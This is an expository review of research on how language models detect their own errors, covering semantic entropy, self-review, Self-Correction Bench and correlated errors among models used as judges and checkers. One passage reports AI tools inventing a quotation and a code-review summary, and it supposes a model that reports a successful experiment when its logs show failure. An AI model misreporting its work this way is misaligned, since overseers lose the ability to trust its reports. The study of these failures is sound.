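A detector of unfamiliar inputs misses errors on familiar questions, such as those about a popular myth. A model can also check an answer by answering the question several more times, or by rereading the answer for mistakes. Neither check needs anyone to mark the answers.

### Semantic entropy

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A model that knows the answer should give it nearly every time, while one that is guessing should vary. But wording varies too, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured how much the meaning varies. Their method has three steps:

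1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Find the probability P(c) of each group c, and compute the semantic entropy, −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of samples in the group, so the method needs only the text of the answers.

One of their example questions is what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers G12D. Suppose ten samples, all worded differently, give G12C five times, G12D three times and G12V twice. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. A measure that treated every wording as a different answer would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, even if all ten meant the same thing.

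| Meaning of the ten samples | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| G12C ten times (right) | 0 |
| G12C five times, G12D three times, G12V twice | 1.03 |
| G12D ten times (wrong) | 0 |

The method detects the guess in the second row but can't distinguish the third row from the first. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't address consistent errors. They call arbitrary errors "confabulations", but Kim, Gal and colleagues use that word for errors that stay the same however the question is worded, which is almost the opposite.

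Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for P(True). The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all long superseded. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports values from 0.72 to 0.84 on the same five question sets. Some mistakes come from how the method groups answers. In one case, it separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" and flagged a right answer. Farquhar and colleagues used a separate model, GPT-3.5, to compare meanings, so their version wasn't strictly internal, but a model could group its own answers.

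Repeated sampling can only show how a model's probability is distributed across possible answers. If a model gives a particular wrong answer half the time, ten samples will all give that answer about once in 1,000 attempts. If it gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, all ten will match about nine times in ten, and even a much larger sample would show little variation.

### Errors that come back every time

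Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors varied and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. The low figure follows almost directly from the definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero. No right answer can have lower entropy than that, so the check can hardly do better than chance.

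Other checks on the same model did better. A probe trained on its activations had an AUROC of 0.79 for self-consistent errors, compared with 0.92 for other errors. Across four models and two question sets, probes scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors. The models' activations therefore contained some information about many of the errors that repeated sampling missed, although the probes had to be trained on labelled answers to detect it.

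Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the Qwen and Llama families. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. In these families, semantic entropy would therefore miss a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Training affects how many such errors a model makes. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models, which had only learned to continue text, with versions trained further as assistants. On 22,267 factual questions, wrong answers with at least 95% confidence were 10 to 35 times as common in the assistants. For Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768. Across ten further samples, 68% of the assistants' confident errors kept recurring. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 for the base models and 0.51, close to chance, for the assistants.

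The chat format caused part of the increase, but with plain prompts, the assistant versions of three models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base versions. A modified training method reduced such errors by up to 35% compared with the standard method. A single system's tendency to repeat errors confidently therefore depends partly on its developers' choices.

A model that reasons, writing out its steps before answering, makes fewer errors, but those errors are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, without changing their weights. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of the model's wrong answers would match. If the wrong answers are 12, 12, 12 and 15, for example, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 50%.

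Reasoning made the remaining errors more likely to agree with each other in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of agreement rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also left fewer errors to find, as the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%.

A model's samples can also agree for reasons other than knowledge. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that a leading model was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where at least 80% of its samples agreed. Althoubi identifies the model as GPT-4.1 and attributes some of the agreement in that study to the order of the multiple-choice options. When the researchers reordered the options, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29%. A system can reorder the options itself, so an internal check could expose some errors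 that repeating the same question would miss.

In longer answers, one false claim can make the next look certain. If a model invents an employer for someone in a biography, a job title at that company follows naturally. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in each series of consecutive false claims. Across four Qwen3 models, the later false claims were nearly four times as common as the first ones.

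### Asking a model to reconsider

Unlike a Self-Proving Model, which has to satisfy a fixed checking program, a model that reviews its own prose can approve whatever it wrote. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) cites a 2023 report by Jie Huang and colleagues that review without outside feedback didn't improve models' reasoning and could lower their accuracy. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a later survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no case where prompting alone had produced successful self-correction, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

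Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that helps explain this. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that review repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Suppose self-review corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 12 percentage points and loses 3. A model that starts at 95% gains 1.5 points and loses 4.75. To break even, the more accurate model would have to correct wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

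Zhang had 29 open models revise their answers to reading, arithmetic and causal reasoning questions. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. The largest gains came where initial accuracy was low. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 381 wrong arithmetic answers and made 44 right ones wrong, but only 17% of its first answers were right, so much of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

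Accuracy after review is a poor measure of whether a model can detect its errors. On the reading test, where every answer was yes or no, Llama 3.1 70B became less accurate after review because it corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones. Yet 43% of the answers it changed had been wrong, compared with 11% of all its first answers. A user who checked only the changed answers, fewer than a tenth of the total, could have found about a third of the model's original errors.

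Self-review can also change almost nothing. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, when small models reviewed their own answers, the number of correct answers on each test changed by at most five, for example from 414 to 416 in mathematics.

The problem persists in the latest models, at least for open-ended judgments. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 248 decisions from real research projects. In each case, an AI agent had proposed a plan and a senior researcher had corrected it. The models read the project's records and chose between the two plans without knowing which was the correction, then reconsidered their choice twice without feedback.

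| Stage | Wrong choices repaired | Right choices spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | – | – | 39.2% |
| First review | 422 | 302 | 44.0% |
| Second review | 264 | 305 | 42.3% |

The gain from the first review isn't evidence that the models detected their errors. They reversed about 28% of their wrong choices and 31% of their right ones. Since most of their initial choices were wrong, reversing choices at random would also have raised their accuracy. The cases exaggerate how unstable the models are in general, because the researchers selected decisions on which the models' responses varied.

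In one case, a small language model had scored zero on some coding tests, and the agent's plan was to try a larger one. The fault was in the scoring program. Claude Opus 5 first chose the larger model. On its first review, it questioned the scoring program and chose the correction, but on its second review it went back to the larger model.

The original agent's mistaken explanations, which were in the project records, seem to have misled the models. Their average accuracy was 55.8% when they saw only the two plans and 39.2% when they could also read the records. *Cross-Context Review* recommends reviewing work in a new session, where the model receives it as outside material.

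### Self-Correction Bench

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a model's response to an error depends on who appears to have made it. In one condition, Tsui placed a wrong answer, such as "3" for 1 + 1, at the start of the model's response and let the model continue. In the other, the same wrong answer to the same question appeared in the user's message. A model that corrected the error only when it appeared in the user's message must therefore have had the knowledge to correct it in both cases.

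The test covered 14 open models without reasoning training. It used trivial tasks, school mathematics problems with errors added to the solutions, and harder problems with errors that language models had really made. Tsui also tried adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own output. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer:

| Type of problem | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own output | Own output, followed by "Wait" |
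|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial tasks | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Tsui measures the gap as a relative shortfall. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a shortfall of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average shortfall was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. Tsui concludes that the models can correct these errors but usually don't.

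The likely reason is that ordinary training examples rarely show a mistake being made and then fixed. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in several collections of these examples, and the typical response contained none. In two large collections used to train reasoning models, the typical response contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced the gap in one small model by 76%. Models already trained to reason had little or no gap, and some corrected their own errors more often than the user's.

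For these errors, the results are strong evidence against the claim that a single system "cannot detect" its mistakes. "Wait" contains no information about the answer, and a system could add it to every response automatically. But every answer in the test was wrong, so the results can't show how often the same prompt would make a model abandon a right answer.

The models also did much worse on their own errors than on inserted ones. When Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4% to 11%. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or may have needed a different prompt. Many of the inserted errors were easy to fix, while a model's own errors are more likely to involve something it doesn't know.

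### Explanations after a mistake

A model can explain a mistake fluently once someone reveals the right answer, but this is weak evidence of good judgment. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, written by people aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked them to match each answer to its author. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and several models usually attributed it to an adult.

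DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy, at 23% when guessing would give 33%, and the highest average confidence, at 88%. After learning the true ages, it used words such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. GPT-4o was about as inaccurate, at 25%, but used such words in only 2 of 114. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate, at 94%, and used them in 18 of 96. How insightful a model's explanations seemed was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

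The study used only three texts, and counting a word doesn't show whether the model was criticising itself. The sessions were also separate, so an explanation in one couldn't affect answers in another. Lee's results don't show whether a model would do better on a new example after explaining its mistake in the same conversation.

Models can also misreport their work before anyone corrects them. Lee reports that AI tools used in the study invented a quotation and a summary of a code review, and that human checking caught both. A false account doesn't prove that the model couldn't detect the problem. For example, a model that reported a successful experiment when its own logs showed a failure would be misreporting information it had.

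## What disagreement between models reveals

A model that reviews its own work can use only its own knowledge, while a second model may know something different. How much the second model helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure.

### Whether a group escapes the limit

Suppose a developer pairs the greyscale camera, which can't tell a red lamp from a green one, with a second camera that has a red filter. A program that receives both pictures can tell the lamps apart. In general, a group can tell apart any two inputs that at least one member can tell apart. If two members represent an input x as φ₁(x) and φ₂(x), the group represents it as the pair (φ₁(x), φ₂(x)), and two inputs share a pair only if both members represent them identically.

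If every model in a group confuses the same two inputs, the group still confuses them. For example, two cameras may both be unable to distinguish a lamp that is switched on from one reflecting the evening sun, and a third camera helps only if it records a difference that the others miss. A group can also lose a distinction that one member makes. If three models vote on the colour of a green lamp and only one correctly classifies it as green, the majority outvotes that model.

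The proofs about constructed problems also apply to groups. Programs that combine their answers by a fixed rule form one larger program, so Putnam's method can build a sequence that defeats the whole group. Conversely, a developer could connect both cameras to one network and call the result a single system. Many models therefore have no logical advantage over one. The reason to use several must be that, in practice, models with different training make different mistakes.

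### The argument for diverse teams

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from groups of AI agents that think differently than from one superintelligent agent. A diverse group explores more possible solutions and is slower to settle on a wrong one. For example, a study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of stomach ulcers, and most researchers blamed excess acid. A few kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right.

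The mathematical support comes from a model that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes a version in which possible solutions lie on a circle and have random values. Each agent looks for a better solution by checking certain positions clockwise from the current one. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that when one agent gets stuck, another continues from the same place, and that the group stops when no member can find an improvement.

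Suppose there are six solutions, worth 10, 0, 30, 5, 20 and 50 in that order. Agent A always looks two places ahead, agent B looks three, and each moves only to a better solution. Starting from the first solution, A moves to the third, worth 30, and stops there because the fifth is worth only 20. B stays at the first because the fourth is worth only 5. A is the better searcher from this starting point, but a second copy of A would also stop at the third solution. A and B together reach the best solution, because B can move from the third to the sixth.

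Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a random group of agents does better than a group of the best agents. One condition is that no agent always finds the best solution alone. Another is that, for every solution except the best, some agent can improve on it.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that these conditions almost contain the conclusion. The theorem assumes a very large pool of agents with many copies of each type. The top performers are all copies of the single best agent, so they all get stuck in the same places. A large enough random group from the pool includes every type, so it always reaches the best solution. Thompson also argued that Hong and Page's computer simulations showed the value of randomness rather than diversity, but Singer disputed this in 2019.

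Thompson's objection matters here because the condition that some agent can always make an improvement amounts to assuming that the group has no shared blind spot. The theorem can't show that a real team of AI models meets this condition. The value of diversity may also depend on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier research found diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more on difficult technical problems.

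Singer and Garzino Demo don't count every collection of AI components as a diverse team. They exclude mixture-of-experts networks, whose parts learn together to reduce a single measure of error. They also think asking one model to criticise itself isn't enough, because the critic will usually have the same gaps in its knowledge. Yet they do count copies of one model that play different roles, such as an economist and a political theorist. Those copies also share training data and weights, so it is unclear why the same objection doesn't apply. Singer and Garzino Demo expect errors to differ most between models with different training data or architectures.

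### How often two models accept the same false claim

Suppose two models judge the same set of false claims. The first accepts a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the term "false agreement" for cases where both models accept the same false claim. If the models err independently, false agreement occurs on a share p₁p₂ of the claims.

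If their errors are correlated, the overlap is larger. Let E₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. The chance that both equal 1 is the average of E₁ × E₂, which is p₁p₂ plus the covariance of E₁ and E₂. The covariance is their correlation, ρ, times their standard deviations, and a variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This gives:

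False agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The table shows the result when one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. The last column shows how many of the more accurate model's errors the other model reveals by disagreeing.

| Error correlation (ρ) | False claims that both accept | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
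| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

The two models can both accept at most 5% of the false claims, because the better model accepts only 5% of them. This overlap can therefore vary tenfold even if each model's accuracy stays the same.

False agreement depends on the models' accuracy as well as the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.36, halving both error rates would lower false agreement from 2.9% to 1.35%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 without changing the error rates would lower it only to 2.2%. A developer who replaces a checker with a less correlated but less accurate one may therefore get more shared errors.

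### Ways to use a second model

In 2017, Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced the deep ensemble, an early way to compare several networks. A developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then averages their predictions. If three networks are 95% sure that a picture shows a cat and two are 95% sure that it shows a dog, the average probability of "cat" is only 59%, so the ensemble is uncertain even though each network is confident.

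Taiga Abe and colleagues found in 2022 that a single larger network could match the benefits of a deep ensemble, including on unfamiliar inputs. This suggests that ensembles worked well mainly because they were bigger, not because they contained several networks. Since an ensemble's members all learn from the same data, they are also likely to repeat any falsehood it contains.

Gorbett and Jana instead compare models from different developers. One model answers a question, and a second reads the answer and computes how probable it finds each token. For an answer of T tokens, the "cross-model perplexity" is:

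exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p(token))

Here p(token) is the probability that the second model assigns to each token, given the question and the answer so far. Suppose the first model answers "1942" when asked when the United States entered the Second World War, and the second assigns that token a probability of 2%. The perplexity is 1/0.02, or 50, which suggests an error. If the first model had answered "1941" and the second had assigned that token 80%, the perplexity would have been 1.25. The method needs no labels, and the second model doesn't have to write an answer.

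On multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B's answers, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50. Qwen was also the more accurate model, but across all pairs, a larger gap in accuracy didn't lead to better error detection on these questions. Gorbett and Jana take this as a sign that the difference in training matters more than the gap in accuracy.

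On general-knowledge questions, a much stronger second model helped. But when Qwen checked Mistral, a model of nearly the same accuracy, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. A second model that lacks the same facts can thus be a worse check than the first model's own uncertainty. Gorbett and Jana did not test a second model that was less accurate than the first.

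The second model can also answer the question itself, which takes more computation, so that the two answers can be compared. On school mathematics problems, this had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for cross-model perplexity. But the second model was often far better at mathematics, which made comparing answers almost like using an answer key. In one pairing, it solved 90% of the problems and the first model solved 24%.

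### Two reviews by one model or by two

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested second models on longer work. The test used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, with five planted errors in each. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written them all. Song compared reviews by Claude in new sessions with reviews by models from other developers.

In the main comparison, one Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors, and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both reviews caught 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%). If Claude and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 together, so they tended to miss the same ones.

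These results don't separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using a better one. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors, and one review by each model found 56.6%. The 95% interval for the difference is −2.1 to 10.3 percentage points, so mixing the models may have added nothing beyond GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, were no better than Claude's.

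The headline figures also come from one of the better runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. A program identified which errors each review had found, partly by looking for matching Korean keywords. In the run behind the headline figures, 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Song didn't check the matches by hand.

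The models seemed to have different strengths. Claude did best on code, but every reviewer from another developer did better than Claude on the tutorials. The other models also raised false alarms of their own, including 136 claims that a feature or tool mentioned in the work didn't exist, perhaps because their training data didn't cover it.

### How far models share errors

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. To make a critical system more reliable, several teams can write the same program separately and use the majority output. This works best if the programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by running a million tests on 27 versions of a program written at two universities. Each version was very reliable, but two or more versions failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict, because programmers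 working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

Language models have much more in common than those programmers did, including a lot of their training text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option exam questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger comparison of 349 models, mostly on ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

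Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers know of no published connection between them. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

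The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how many of the first model's errors a second model shares. Random choice is also a low standard, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. In a few cases, the answers marked wrong may be right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong, including one where all 37 chose the same answer. It attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

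Shared errors can distort any process that relies on several models. When one model grades another, it marks their shared mistakes as correct, and Kim and colleagues found that this gave weaker models higher grades than they deserved. They also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so some of the models' agreement may have been correct.

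Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. An earlier measure, error consistency, subtracts this expected figure:

Error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

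If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability the models assign to each option. Among 130 open models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, and Goel and colleagues don't know why.

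Better models can produce less false agreement even as their errors become more correlated. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.3, they both accept the same false claim 3.7% of the time. If later versions each accept 5%, with a correlation of 0.5, that falls to 2.6%. However, the second model is now a weaker check on the first, because it rejects only 48% of the false claims the first accepts, down from 63%.

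### What nine votes are worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ̄, into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges:

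Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ̄)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. On two similar tests, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the judges by accuracy or combining their votes in other established ways recovered little of the lost accuracy.

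Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when all the models make the same mistake, their agreement can look like confirmation. It suggests treating unanimous answers to ambiguous or novel questions as a possible warning sign. In Kohli's test, unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, well above the panel's overall accuracy. Agreement was evidence that an answer was right, but much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent models would have been.

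Some of the "errors" in this test may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the test deliberately includes questions that divide people. If the models all choose the same minority reading, their errors will look highly correlated. People disagreed with the majority in more varied ways, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on Kohli's three tests. The models also had only 2.0 effective votes when picking the better of two responses, so their correlated errors aren't confined to this type of question.

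Making the panel larger doesn't help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on the same three kinds of test. When the purpose was instead to estimate what share of people would give each answer, the same panels did as well as about 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

### Shared errors with and without contradictions

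Measuring false agreement normally requires labels, which people often don't have when they use a model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana therefore look for contradictions. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models accept both, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. The rate of false agreement must be at least the fraction of pairs on which this happens.

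The test misses shared errors that are consistent. If both models wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they look the same as two models that agree on the truth. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of opposing claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the test finds six shared errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so the test misses their errors.

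Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better guarantee is possible from the models' verdicts alone. The verdicts would be the same if the other claim in a pair were true, so a consistent shared error looks the same as a correct answer. A better estimate requires labels or an assumption about how the models' errors are related.

A model can also run the contradiction test on itself, so it can detect without a second model that it has accepted two opposite claims. A second model would be most valuable for exposing the first model's consistent errors, but it can expose only the ones it doesn't share.

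The researchers tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They read each model's verdict in two ways, from the probability it gave to answering "yes" and from a probe on its activations. The models tended to answer "yes" too often, so the researchers adjusted the threshold until both methods accepted the same share of claims. After this adjustment, when two models' text answers accepted the same claim in a pair, that claim was false 8% to 37% of the time on three of the datasets. The contradiction test could guarantee only 2% to 11%. On a dataset of simple factual statements, the shared error rate was below 3%.

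Using probes instead of text answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. The reduction came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). The comparison favours the probes because only the probes were trained on labelled examples.

Mixing model families had little effect on false agreement. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. That rise may be due to the sample, because two families each had only one model, which was less accurate and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without those two models, false agreement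 stayed at 8.4%.

The gain is small because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the models' individual error rates account for the rest. Differences between particular pairs were much larger, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. Gorbett and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a second model by measuring its accuracy and shared errors on realistic examples, rather than by its family.

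They also trained a classifier to find the false claims among those that both models had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of claim it had trained on and 0.64 on new kinds. Activations from one model worked as well as activations from both, and probes trained to tell true claims from false ones did better, at 0.90. Errors that two models share can thus leave signs inside a single model. These signs would help an internal check, although training probes to detect them requires labels.

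In the experiment, the models gave one-word verdicts on claims from existing datasets, without reasoning first. Their errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another has written.

### Evidence that diversity helps

Other studies have found clearer benefits from combining different models. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used models to check product information for online shopping, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. They made 21 judges by pairing each of seven models from different developers with three versions of the instructions. In this test, changing the model helped more than changing its role or prompt. Three different models with one set of instructions each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three sets of instructions.

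No single judge did better than all 21 together, even though their errors had an average correlation of 0.36. That correlation makes the 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent votes, only slightly more than Kohli's nine judges were worth. So a low number of effective votes doesn't prove that a panel is no better than its best member.

The test was somewhat biased in the panel's favour. Scarinci and colleagues started with labels produced by a program and accepted them without human review whenever most of the panel agreed with them, which happened for 89% of the products. An expert later checked 400 of these labels and rejected 12, so the bias is probably small. The expert rejected none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed. Unanimous agreement was more reliable here than in Kohli's test, perhaps because product descriptions leave less room for interpretation.

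Choosing a panel's members carefully can also help. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with judges whose errors were more distinctive. This raised a measure of the panels' diversity by 25% to 56% and their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed models were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower, so a weaker model can be more useful than another strong model that repeats the others' mistakes. However, the gains in accuracy were small, and Li and colleagues needed human labels to find the replacements.

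Differences between models can be useful in training too. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already learned the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the smaller models' 79.2%. They improved most on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes, though this relationship was much weaker after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

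Models also differ in which kinds of question they get wrong. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses questions written by students on an AI course, which people find easy but leading models had got wrong. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same on text questions (84% and 83%), but Gemini scored higher on questions about images (67% compared with 59%). DeepSeek-V4 did especially well at manipulating individual letters. Sending each question to the most suitable model could give better results than using any one of them alone.

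A team of models would still struggle with some tasks. For example, no model scored above 60% on counting the objects in a picture. Comparing their answers would reveal many of the errors if the models miscount different pictures, but not if they miscount the same pictures in the same way. Someone would then have to count the objects to find the errors.
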